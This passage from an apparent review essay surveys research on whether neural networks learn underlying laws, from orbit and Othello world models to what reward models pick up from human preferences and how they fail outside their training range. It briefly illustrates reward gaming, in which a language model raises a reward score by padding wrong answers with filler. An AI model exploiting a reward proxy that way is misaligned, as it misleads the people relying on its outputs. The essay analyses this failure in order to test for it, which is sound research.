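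The model's range is narrow, though, and nobody has shown that its parts can be reused. Its rule about children, for example, is only an adjustment for groups of pedestrians who cross illegally. People who hold the principle that we shouldn't blame someone who could not have known better should also go easier on a child who takes something from a shop, or on an adult who was misled. The model doesn't cover those cases, so the adjustment may reflect the wider principle or just a habit that applies to roads.

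One test would be to use the values fitted to car dilemmas, without refitting them, to predict whom people would give the last seat in a lifeboat or the last dose of a medicine. If the predictions held up, the model would have captured something more general than a pattern in one experiment. Until someone does this, it is best to regard the model as a well-tested phenomenological regularity. The same is true of the programs that predict choices for reward, which have succeeded with new subjects but not yet with new tasks.

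### What could ethics build in?

Lemos and colleagues could recover Newton's law because they already knew what the objects were, how forces combine, and which changes make no difference. A search for moral principles would need some counterpart to each of these.

The objects were easy to specify in the Moral Machine because the experiment had only 20 kinds of character and a few circumstances. Everyday moral problems don't come with such a list, and if we leave a feature out of any list we write for them, no formula built from that list can include it.

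The natural counterpart to adding forces is adding up considerations, as one might with Ross's duties. Agrawal and colleagues assumed this rather than discovering it, and they acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong. It works fairly well, since the first model came within five percentage points of the ceiling. But the experiment with the girl and the old woman shows that it sometimes fails, much as Dancy's holism would lead us to expect. The assumption can be tested by adding the same person to both sides and seeing whether anyone's choice changes.

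Impartiality could constrain a value model as symmetry constrains a physics model. Lemos and colleagues pushed their network to treat all directions in space alike, and a value model could likewise be pushed to treat all people alike unless they differ in some morally relevant way. This would have helped Guarini's small network, which could become biased against men or women.

But people are not impartial. In the Moral Machine they tended to save women over men and athletes over large people. If particles behaved differently in different directions, physicists would give up the symmetry, but a developer who finds that people favour athletes might reasonably keep it and conclude that the judgments are biased. That is a moral decision that can't be derived from the data. A model built this way might extrapolate much better than one without any structure, but how well it represents human values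 would depend on whether the developer was right about impartiality.

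## Does a network that predicts well learn the law behind its data?

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that already had much of mechanics built into it. Most networks have no such knowledge built in. A language model, for example, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Many researchers hope that prediction alone is enough for such a network to learn a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules that generate its data.

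Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether networks trained on planetary orbits learn the law behind them. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its position very accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and can also be used to work out things that Kepler's laws can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned either Kepler's laws or Newton's.

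### A network trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets. The planets followed Newton's laws, except that the simulation left out their tiny pull on one another. The network received the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months and learned to predict the next position.

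On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A planet doesn't move far in one step, so repeating its last position would also have been fairly accurate. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

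Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) to output the gravitational force on a planet. If the network already worked with forces, it should have needed few examples. The researchers started with the eight planets of our solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces. They rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which left only distance and direction to work out. The network predicted the remaining forces poorly.

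Next they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas. Two of them were:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Here m₁ is the planet's mass and r is its distance from the star. Neither formula resembles Newton's law, and the first doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

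Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, so the network computed the same function throughout. The five formulas more likely differed because no short formula described the network's output well.

The second test was also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulations. The network could learn a planet's mass only from the two points in each test orbit for which it had received the true force. But this difficulty can't explain the whole failure, because the rescaling had removed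 the masses from the solar-system test. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect their motion, and the search again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, whole orbits with the true force values at ten points on each, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, but these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

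### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which uses the way a learner generalises from a small dataset to show which cases it treats as alike.

To use the probe, researchers first choose a world model to test for, which assigns every input to a state. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. They then make many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' outputs on new inputs. If the number of states is finite and the outputs are 0 or 1, the probe gives two measures:

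respecting state = chance that two inputs in the same state get the same output

distinguishing state = 1 − chance that two inputs in different states get the same output

Both are needed, because a network that gave every input the same output would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

The researchers assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, so even a perfect learner gives two different states the same output half the time and scores 0.5 on the second formula. They rescale the published scores to correct for this. A sentence in their appendix says that 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing, but then says that large values are better. The caption of the main results also gives 1 as perfect, and the formulas support this, since the first score rises as a network treats inputs in the same state more alike.

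A high score for distinguishing state can be misleading. A network that guesses at random gives two different states the same output half the time, as a perfect learner does, so it gets the top score on this measure. The guessing shows up only in its score for respecting state.

Because orbits have infinitely many states, Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network by comparing it with a learner that had direct access to the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

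### The board or the legal moves?

Experiments with the board game Othello had seemed to offer good evidence that prediction leads to world models. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board, and each move can change the colour of tiles already there. Researchers train networks on lists of moves without showing them the board. In 2023, Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found that simple predictors could largely recover the state of the board from such a network's internal activity. Nanda and colleagues also found that the result depended on how the researchers described the board, for example by the colour of each tile or by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

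Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello games and applied their probe to each. The table gives the share of each network's top predictions that were legal moves, followed by its probe scores. The last two columns show the score for distinguishing boards separately for pairs that allowed the same next moves and pairs that did not.

| Network | Legal moves | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards with the same legal moves | Distinguishing boards with different legal moves |
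|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at telling two boards apart when the boards allowed the same moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true board exactly. The researchers suggest that the networks recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves, which is all their training required. Part of the gap in the table may have a simpler cause, since boards that allow the same moves are probably also more alike in other ways.

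Similarly, the earlier paper *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) analyzed an Othello network's internal computations and found many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent model of the board.

Yet the networks had learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues gave them three new tasks that depend on the tiles. On one, saying which player has more tiles, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer of the same design. On the probe, the untrained transformer did as well as the trained one at respecting the board (0.71 against 0.70) and better at distinguishing boards (0.84 against 0.62). From the probe alone, it would seem that learning Othello had made the transformer worse at handling the board.

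The researchers combine the two probe scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and report that networks with better scores did better on the new tasks, with correlations of up to 0.97. But they give only the size of each correlation, and the published scores show that the relationship is negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The main cause is the RNN without Othello training, which scored 0.23 for respecting the board and 0.99 for distinguishing boards, close to what random guessing would give. Its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. The ratio is therefore not a reliable sign that a network will do well on new tasks.

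### Two steps or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They first examined how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by 768 initially random numbers. At first, the numbers for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together.

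It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the true coordinates, R² was 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. In smaller experiments, they found that the error in this internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to bring it back down.

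They then gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. The network no longer has to learn a map, but small errors build up when it continues from its own predictions. They reduced this buildup by adding random noise to past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, the new version predicted orbits better than the version with bins for every amount of data they tried.

The new network still did not represent forces precisely. For that, the researchers had to limit how much of the past it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's two latest positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step is short:

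next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the effect of the star's pull. By contrast, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it works better with many past positions.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions each network could use. They then used a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to some quantity without changing the network. With a context of 2, the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape and direction of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse.

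The networks with longer contexts also predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would have picked the Keplerian one.

The two-step limit is a much weaker assumption than those Lemos and colleagues built in, but it still supplies part of the physics. Given two positions, acceleration is the only unknown in the equation above, so the limit pushes the network towards computing it. The star's pull also followed the same formula with the same constant in every simulated system, so the network did not need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

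### Did fine-tuning destroy what it measured?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the way Vafa and colleagues tested their network. Full fine-tuning can alter every parameter, so a failure afterwards may reflect damage done by the test and not a gap in what the network had learned. They propose freezing the network and fitting only a linear probe:

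predicted force = W h + b

Here h is a list of 768 numbers from a late layer of the network, and W and b are the fitted weights. The same weights must fit every orbit at every moment. A probe this simple can't compute an inverse-square law from positions, so it can succeed only if the network has already done most of that computation.

Researchers repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits outside its training range.

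| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Full fine-tuning left the early layers almost unchanged, but activity in the deeper layers no longer resembled the original. A planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to decode from those layers, but its mass did not. A network needs the distance to calculate an inverse-square force.

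This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information a network already has, but it is less convincing as a repeat of the original experiment. Internò and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues had tried several smaller rates in the solar-system test and chosen 0.0002 because it gave the lowest error on held-out data. A rate five times higher may have done more damage. Internò and colleagues also blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That was true of the test on our own solar system, but the five strange formulas came from thousands of systems whose stars had different masses.

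Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on a simulated supernova, and all the networks predicted it badly. Linear probes on the frozen networks barely recovered the energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71 because it taught the network something new. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the two methods gave nearly the same result (0.83 for the frozen probe and 0.81 after fine-tuning), so fine-tuning doesn't always do serious damage.

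The frozen orbit network contained only an approximation to Newton's law. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe's predictions was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and it did not include the masses. A simpler candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. In a test on our solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the predicted strength of the force on Uranus was off by about 70%.

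Their result also doesn't show whether the network was Newtonian or Keplerian. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, but Liu and colleagues could read the force with an R² of about 0.9 from a network that represented ellipses almost perfectly. A force that depends on position will often be partly readable from any detailed representation of an orbit, whether or not the network uses that force to make predictions. Internò and colleagues did not report how well a probe could read the ellipse from their network, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

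Internò and colleagues weakened one of the arguments in *From Kepler to Newton*. Liu and colleagues had called the network's poor map of positions a "deal breaker", because a network needs accurate distances to calculate forces. But they measured the map only where positions enter the network. Internò and colleagues found that the force became easier to read in deeper layers, so those layers can apparently compensate partly for the poor map.

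### Better physics without better forecasts

If networks use physical quantities to make predictions, training them to represent those quantities might improve their forecasts. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a transformer about the same size as the one in the original experiment, trained on 100,000 orbits instead of ten million sequences. During training, some versions also had to output a physical quantity for each planet, such as the force on it or its angular momentum. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance from its star and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The networks did not use these extra outputs when forecasting.

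Each network received 32 observed steps and then predicted the next 128 on its own. The plain network, which had no extra output, had an average squared error of 1.08 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Training on angular momentum reduced the error to 0.14, while training on force raised it to 4.88. These averages are unstable, since five runs of the plain network gave errors from 0.08 to 2.97. Even so, the networks trained on force, the quantity that Newton's law describes, show no sign of forecasting better.

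Training on angular momentum improved forecasts more consistently, in all five runs. But conservation may not be the reason, because training on a quantity that is not conserved gave better forecasts than angular momentum did in two of the five. Training on angular momentum also didn't make it easier to teach the networks about force afterwards.

In another comparison, Christou and colleagues gave the networks the planets' masses and past velocities as inputs. Training on angular momentum reduced the average forecast error from 0.23 to 0.14. But it also made the forecasts less physically consistent, because the angular momentum of the predicted orbits, which should have stayed constant, drifted 23 times as much as it did without this training.

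In an experiment with pendulums, researchers estimated the ratio of gravity to the pendulum's length from images and used it to forecast the swing. A correction to the observed motion reduced the error in this ratio from 21% to 12%, but the forecast error rose from 0.49 to 0.55 radians.

Christou and colleagues also applied linear probes to four frozen orbit networks. The probes predicted acceleration barely better than a guess of zero, although the networks' forecast errors were only 0.06 to 0.20. This doesn't directly contradict Internò and colleagues, who probed for force in a network with different inputs and much more training data. The orbit networks may also have represented acceleration in a form that a linear probe can't recover. But the result shows that accurate forecasting doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover acceleration.

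One of their tests directly checks whether a network applies the right rule to a new case. They added a second planet that did not pull on the first, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. The plain network's error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to 197. Assuming that the planet stood still would have given an error of 5.1. Another version, which compared the distances and motions of pairs of bodies, had made the best forecasts on ordinary orbits, but its error rose from 0.6 to more than 12,000.

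The network was trained only on single-planet systems, so it was extrapolating when it had difficulty with systems of several planets. A system that calculated the star's pull on each planet separately would have had no difficulty. The researchers could fix the problem by running the network on one planet at a time, but only because they already knew that the planets did not affect one another.

### Prediction, representation and use

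A network can predict familiar orbits extremely well without representing the force precisely, and the more accurate of two networks may be the one that fits ellipses. Training a network to predict can also give it a good representation of the force, as it did when the context was two steps, but accuracy on familiar orbits doesn't show whether this has happened.

Internò and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues may both be right about representation, because they tested different things. Probing a frozen network measures what information can be read from it, while fine-tuning shows what the network does when adapted to a new task. Someone who intends to adapt a network needs the fine-tuning test even if a probe finds the right information inside. This applies to reward models, which developers make by adapting pretrained language models. A language model might contain information about what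 makes an answer good that this further training damages or leaves unused.

Whether the networks use the law to make their predictions remains open. Researchers could test this by changing the part of a network's internal activity that represents the force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires. None of these four studies reports such an experiment. For now, the best evidence comes from new situations, such as the added planet, where a network that applied the law would succeed and one that relied on familiar patterns would probably fail.

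## What do reward models pick up from human preferences?

Researchers have no equivalent of Newton's law to check a reward model against, so those who analyse these models try to find out which comparisons a model has only memorised and which features of an answer raise its score.

### Separating memory from general rules

A reward model may rank a pair of answers correctly because it learned something general, or because it saw that pair in training. To separate these, Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation:

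memorisation of a pair = average probability of the rater's choice when the pair is in the training data − the same average when it is held out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on a pair give the rater's choice an average probability of 0.95, while models trained without it give 0.55. Memorisation is the difference, 0.40. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the models would have got the pair right without training on it. The difference is also near zero for a pair that every model gets wrong, so the researchers examined both averages as well as the difference.

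They trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, leaving out about a fifth of the raters each time. Each pair of answers was therefore in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs rated by about 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs rated by about 770 people, with all answers from a single language model.

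The researchers then described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They trained a small network to predict the results for each pair from the differences between its two answers and from information about the rater and the model that wrote each answer. The table shows how much some groups of features influenced these predictions on average, both for pairs the reward models had seen in training and for pairs they had not.

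| Features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, held out | Community, seen | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

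### Strong preferences, familiar authors and long answers

PRISM's raters scored each answer from 1 to 100. On pairs they had trained on, the reward models did much better when the rater's two scores were far apart than when they were close. On new pairs, they did only slightly better when the scores were far apart. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. In their view, a good reward model would handle clear cases by general rules and use its memory for close or controversial ones.

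The training method partly explains this result on PRISM, because the researchers included the strength of each preference in the models' training objective. They didn't do this for Community Alignment, where they estimated preference strength from prompts that several people had answered, but they found a similar pattern.

The held-out results on PRISM are better evidence about whether the models learned principles. A strong preference should usually have an obvious reason, such as a serious mistake in the losing answer. A model that had learned the raters' reasons should find such pairs easier even when they are new, but these models found them only barely easier. Differences in how raters used the 100-point scale may hide some of the relationship between preference strength and difficulty.

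The models also memorised accidents of how the data were collected. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names but could apparently tell them apart by style, and they gave higher scores to answers from the ones people usually preferred. When a rater chose an answer from an unpopular language model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair.

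In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for raters with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of them were recruited in a second round aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of the recruitment. But education and recruitment round overlap so much that their effects can't be separated in this data. These raters may have wanted different things from an answer, in which case the models failed to generalise to a real difference in preferences.

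Length and compliance, by contrast, influenced the results about twice as much on held-out pairs as on seen ones. The models easily generalised to new pairs in which the longer or more compliant answer won, but they had to memorise the exceptions, including refusals that raters preferred and winning answers of a single word. Flattery and similar behaviour had little effect overall. When raters preferred an answer that accepted the user's framing without question, the models often failed to predict that choice on held-out pairs, so they had not simply learned to reward agreement.

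Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralising simple cues. Their evidence shows that the models rely on length, but it is weaker support for the claim that they rely on it too much, because any learner has to use general cues more on pairs it hasn't memorised. If the longer answer wins 65% of the time, a model that gives length exactly the right weight will still get many of the exceptions wrong.

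The results also have limits. The reward models were built on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave better held-out accuracy (65% instead of 63% on PRISM, and 72% instead of 69% on Community Alignment). The models therefore probably memorised more than models trained for accuracy would have. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results on PRISM, with slightly more memorisation. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. They also note that their results are associations, and that finding causes would require changing what happens inside the models.

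### Which features raise the score?

An earlier study gives a more favourable picture. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of a small open reward model, from before and after it was trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

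score = a constant for the prompt + the sum of the effects of the features present

Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other labels were the same. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the comparisons had therefore shifted the score away from style and towards harmlessness, which the raters were asked to care about.

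The trained model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the model ranked as the raters did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked the other way. GPT-4 Turbo and the trained model might be making the same mistake, though, so their agreement doesn't prove that the raters were wrong.

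Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred answer less positive in tone, the odds of a new error rose by 13%. The effect is small, but it comes from changing the texts, so it is better evidence than the formula of what the score depends on.

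A formula like this can only include features that someone has thought to name. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction. These networks learn to rebuild a long list of internal numbers from a few active features, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used them on seven preference datasets to find how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, for example in whether they use emojis. A small number of readable features provided most of the power to explain the raters' choices. An earlier version of the research, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that between five and ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

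This compression is one mark of a principle, but the features' effects varied between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while raters in PRISM and Anthropic's dataset disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model could learn that jokes are good or bad depending on which dataset it was trained on, and would need a rule about when jokes are welcome to fit both preferences.

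Movva and colleagues also corrected the labels of the harmful LMArena examples, which led to a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the labels changed what a model learned. The features themselves are less certain. Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the published features and got many near-duplicates when they tried a similar method using a different language model's internal numbers.

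Researchers using sparse autoencoders have also found features that sound like moral reasons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one that was active on ethical considerations, including privacy and respect, and whose activity was associated with human preference. GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them, so it could easily have given the same name to a feature that responds to ethical vocabulary and one that responds to whether an answer is ethical.

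### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took a different approach that needed no list of features. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of text that a language model handles as single units.

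Models trained for similar purposes gave quite different rankings. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" highest and the other "freedom". All ten rankings were positively correlated, but they differed enough that Christian and colleagues reject the assumption that reward models are interchangeable. The models also tended to score more common words higher, even though how common a word is has nothing to do with how great the thing it names is.

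The lowest scores reveal more. The model that favoured "love" scored "pathologist" among its two dozen worst answers, close to "killers" and "massacres". The word is harmless, but it often appears in writing about violent death. The model that favoured "freedom" gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues think that words for minority groups score badly because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, the models learned to associate these words with hateful text, and therefore gave low scores to words for the groups that such text attacks.

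The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the training data. One-word answers are also unlike the paragraphs that reward models usually score, so a model might score the same words sensibly in a full answer. Still, if a model had learned that hatred makes these texts bad, we would not expect it to penalise the name of a group on its own.

Reward models can also share biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with public opinion on 493 survey questions. How closely a model matched the public depended mainly on the model, but the demographic groups whose opinions were matched best tended to be the same across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The reward models may have inherited this pattern from the language models they were built on rather than learned it from raters.

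### A reward model with 19 labelled scores

Developers can also build features into a reward model instead of searching for them afterwards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which gives each answer 19 scores, including ones for helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, so safety can count for much more when someone asks about weapons than when they ask about algebra. This resembles Ross's theory of duties, with an added method for combining them.

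Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. They corrected each one as follows:

adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

Each score has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This stops the model from rewarding length in general. But if the longer answers in that dataset really were more helpful, the correction also removes credit they deserved.

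Labels make scores easier to read but don't guarantee that they measure what their names suggest. In 2026, an independent auditor checked how often each of ArmoRM's scores was higher for the answer that people had rated better. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, this happened only 43% of the time for helpfulness and 39% for verbosity, both worse than chance. The auditor then used pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, chosen separately for each quality so that the answers differed by at least two points out of four on that quality and by no more than one point on the others. On these pairs, the rates rose to 67% for helpfulness and 95% for verbosity.

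If raters in Anthropic's dataset preferred less wordy answers, a perfect measure of verbosity would usually be higher for the losing answer, so the 39% is not evidence that the score fails to measure verbosity. Only the pairs that isolate one quality test whether a score fits its label. On those pairs, the verbosity score did very well and the helpfulness score only moderately well.

The rest of the audit is less reliable. Several of its score names, such as "engagement" and "relevance", aren't among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list. HelpSteer2 is also close to ArmoRM's training data, because Wang and colleagues trained five of the scores on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which has ratings for the same five qualities.

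### When is a cue a fair proxy?

Much of this evidence can also be read as reward models using sensible cues to what people prefer. People do care about harmlessness, longer answers often contain more information, and users usually want a chatbot to do what they ask. Even recognising an author's style is a sensible way to predict preferences if some language models write better answers, and on PRISM the language models with the highest reward scores were mostly the ones raters liked best too. A reward model that can't check every fact in an answer should use such cues.

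This defence works better for reward models used as predictors than for those used as training targets, because training changes the answers they score. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for every hundred words. If two answers are of similar length, the correct one scores higher. But a wrong answer with 300 extra words of filler scores higher than a short correct one, and the language model can always add more filler.

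The features found so far also don't show what the score depends on. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this in ArmoRM and another reward model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model's score is a weighted sum, so Nadaf could split it exactly into one contribution from each component of the network. Nadaf then replaced a component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other answer in the pair, and measured how much the score changed.

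Components with large contributions did not reliably have large effects. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in the other model, where 1 would be a perfect match. Changing one component also changes what later components do, and other parts of the network may compensate. Nadaf tested parts of a network, not features such as length or harmlessness, but features may also accompany a high score without causing it.

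Researchers have to vary the reason people prefer an answer separately from its correlates to tell which one a reward model has learned. For the PRISM question about South Africa's president, they could write four answers: a short correct one, a short wrong one, and a version of each padded with filler. A model that had learned to value correctness would score both correct answers above both wrong ones, however much filler they added, while a model that had learned only to favor length would put the two padded answers first.

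Harmlessness needs a similar test, because a model might reward the wording of refusals instead of the avoidance of harm. Researchers could have the model score a refusal and a helpful answer to each of two requests, one about how to kill a neighbour and one about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model had learned the reason for refusing, it would score the refusal higher for the first request and the helpful answer higher for the second.

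People also have to judge the altered answers, or the test will only compare the model with the researchers' idea of a good reason. If raters still prefer the padded answer when they can see that it adds nothing, length is one of their reasons. A model that rewards length has then learned their preferences correctly, even if its developers wish the raters had different ones.

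## What happens when value models meet cases outside their training range?

A case can fall outside a value model's training range because it involves a new subject, because a small change of wording has turned a familiar case into a different one, or because optimisation has produced an answer unlike any that people have judged. Reward models often perform well on new subjects. They perform much worse when a change separates the reason for a judgment from the cues that usually accompany it, and optimisation tends to select for such changes.

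### New languages and new subjects

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated its test cases into French, Spanish and German. The model agreed with people 72.3% of the time on the English originals. Translating only the text to be summarised lowered agreement slightly, to 70.3%. Translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%, and translating both lowered it to 64.4%.

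The model's confidence fell less than its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 14.5 percentage points in English and about 20 with translated summaries. LeVine and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when the summaries were lightly damaged, but the drop in confidence caught up when the damage was heavy. The model's confidence was therefore most misleading just outside its training range, where the input still looked fairly normal.

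The scores gave some indication that the translated pairs were outside the training range. Given one translated pair and one English pair, a measure based on the combined size of each pair's two scores could identify the translated one about 77% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the difference between scores, so the measure is not guaranteed to work for another reward model.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models built from LLaMA, an early open language model, on 69 distribution shifts. The models often generalized well. After training on answers to Python programming problems, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. It may have learned a general principle, such as preferring whichever answer follows the instruction.

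The researchers then wrote cases in which the answer that followed the instruction lacked qualities that such answers usually have. In one, the user asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that broke the instruction in such cases. When the user asked for a wrong answer, they tended to prefer the right one. Larger models did better when the subject changed, but on average they did no better on these specially written cases.

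Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from 15 shifts between training cases and new kinds of cases, all of them hard for ordinary training. The best method they tested used a direction inside the network that separated good answers from bad ones, but it did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15. Ordinary training directly on the new kinds of cases gave an average accuracy of 94%, so the models were capable of the tasks but had learned something else from the original data. Because the researchers chose the shifts for their difficulty, the results don't show how often reward models fail in general.

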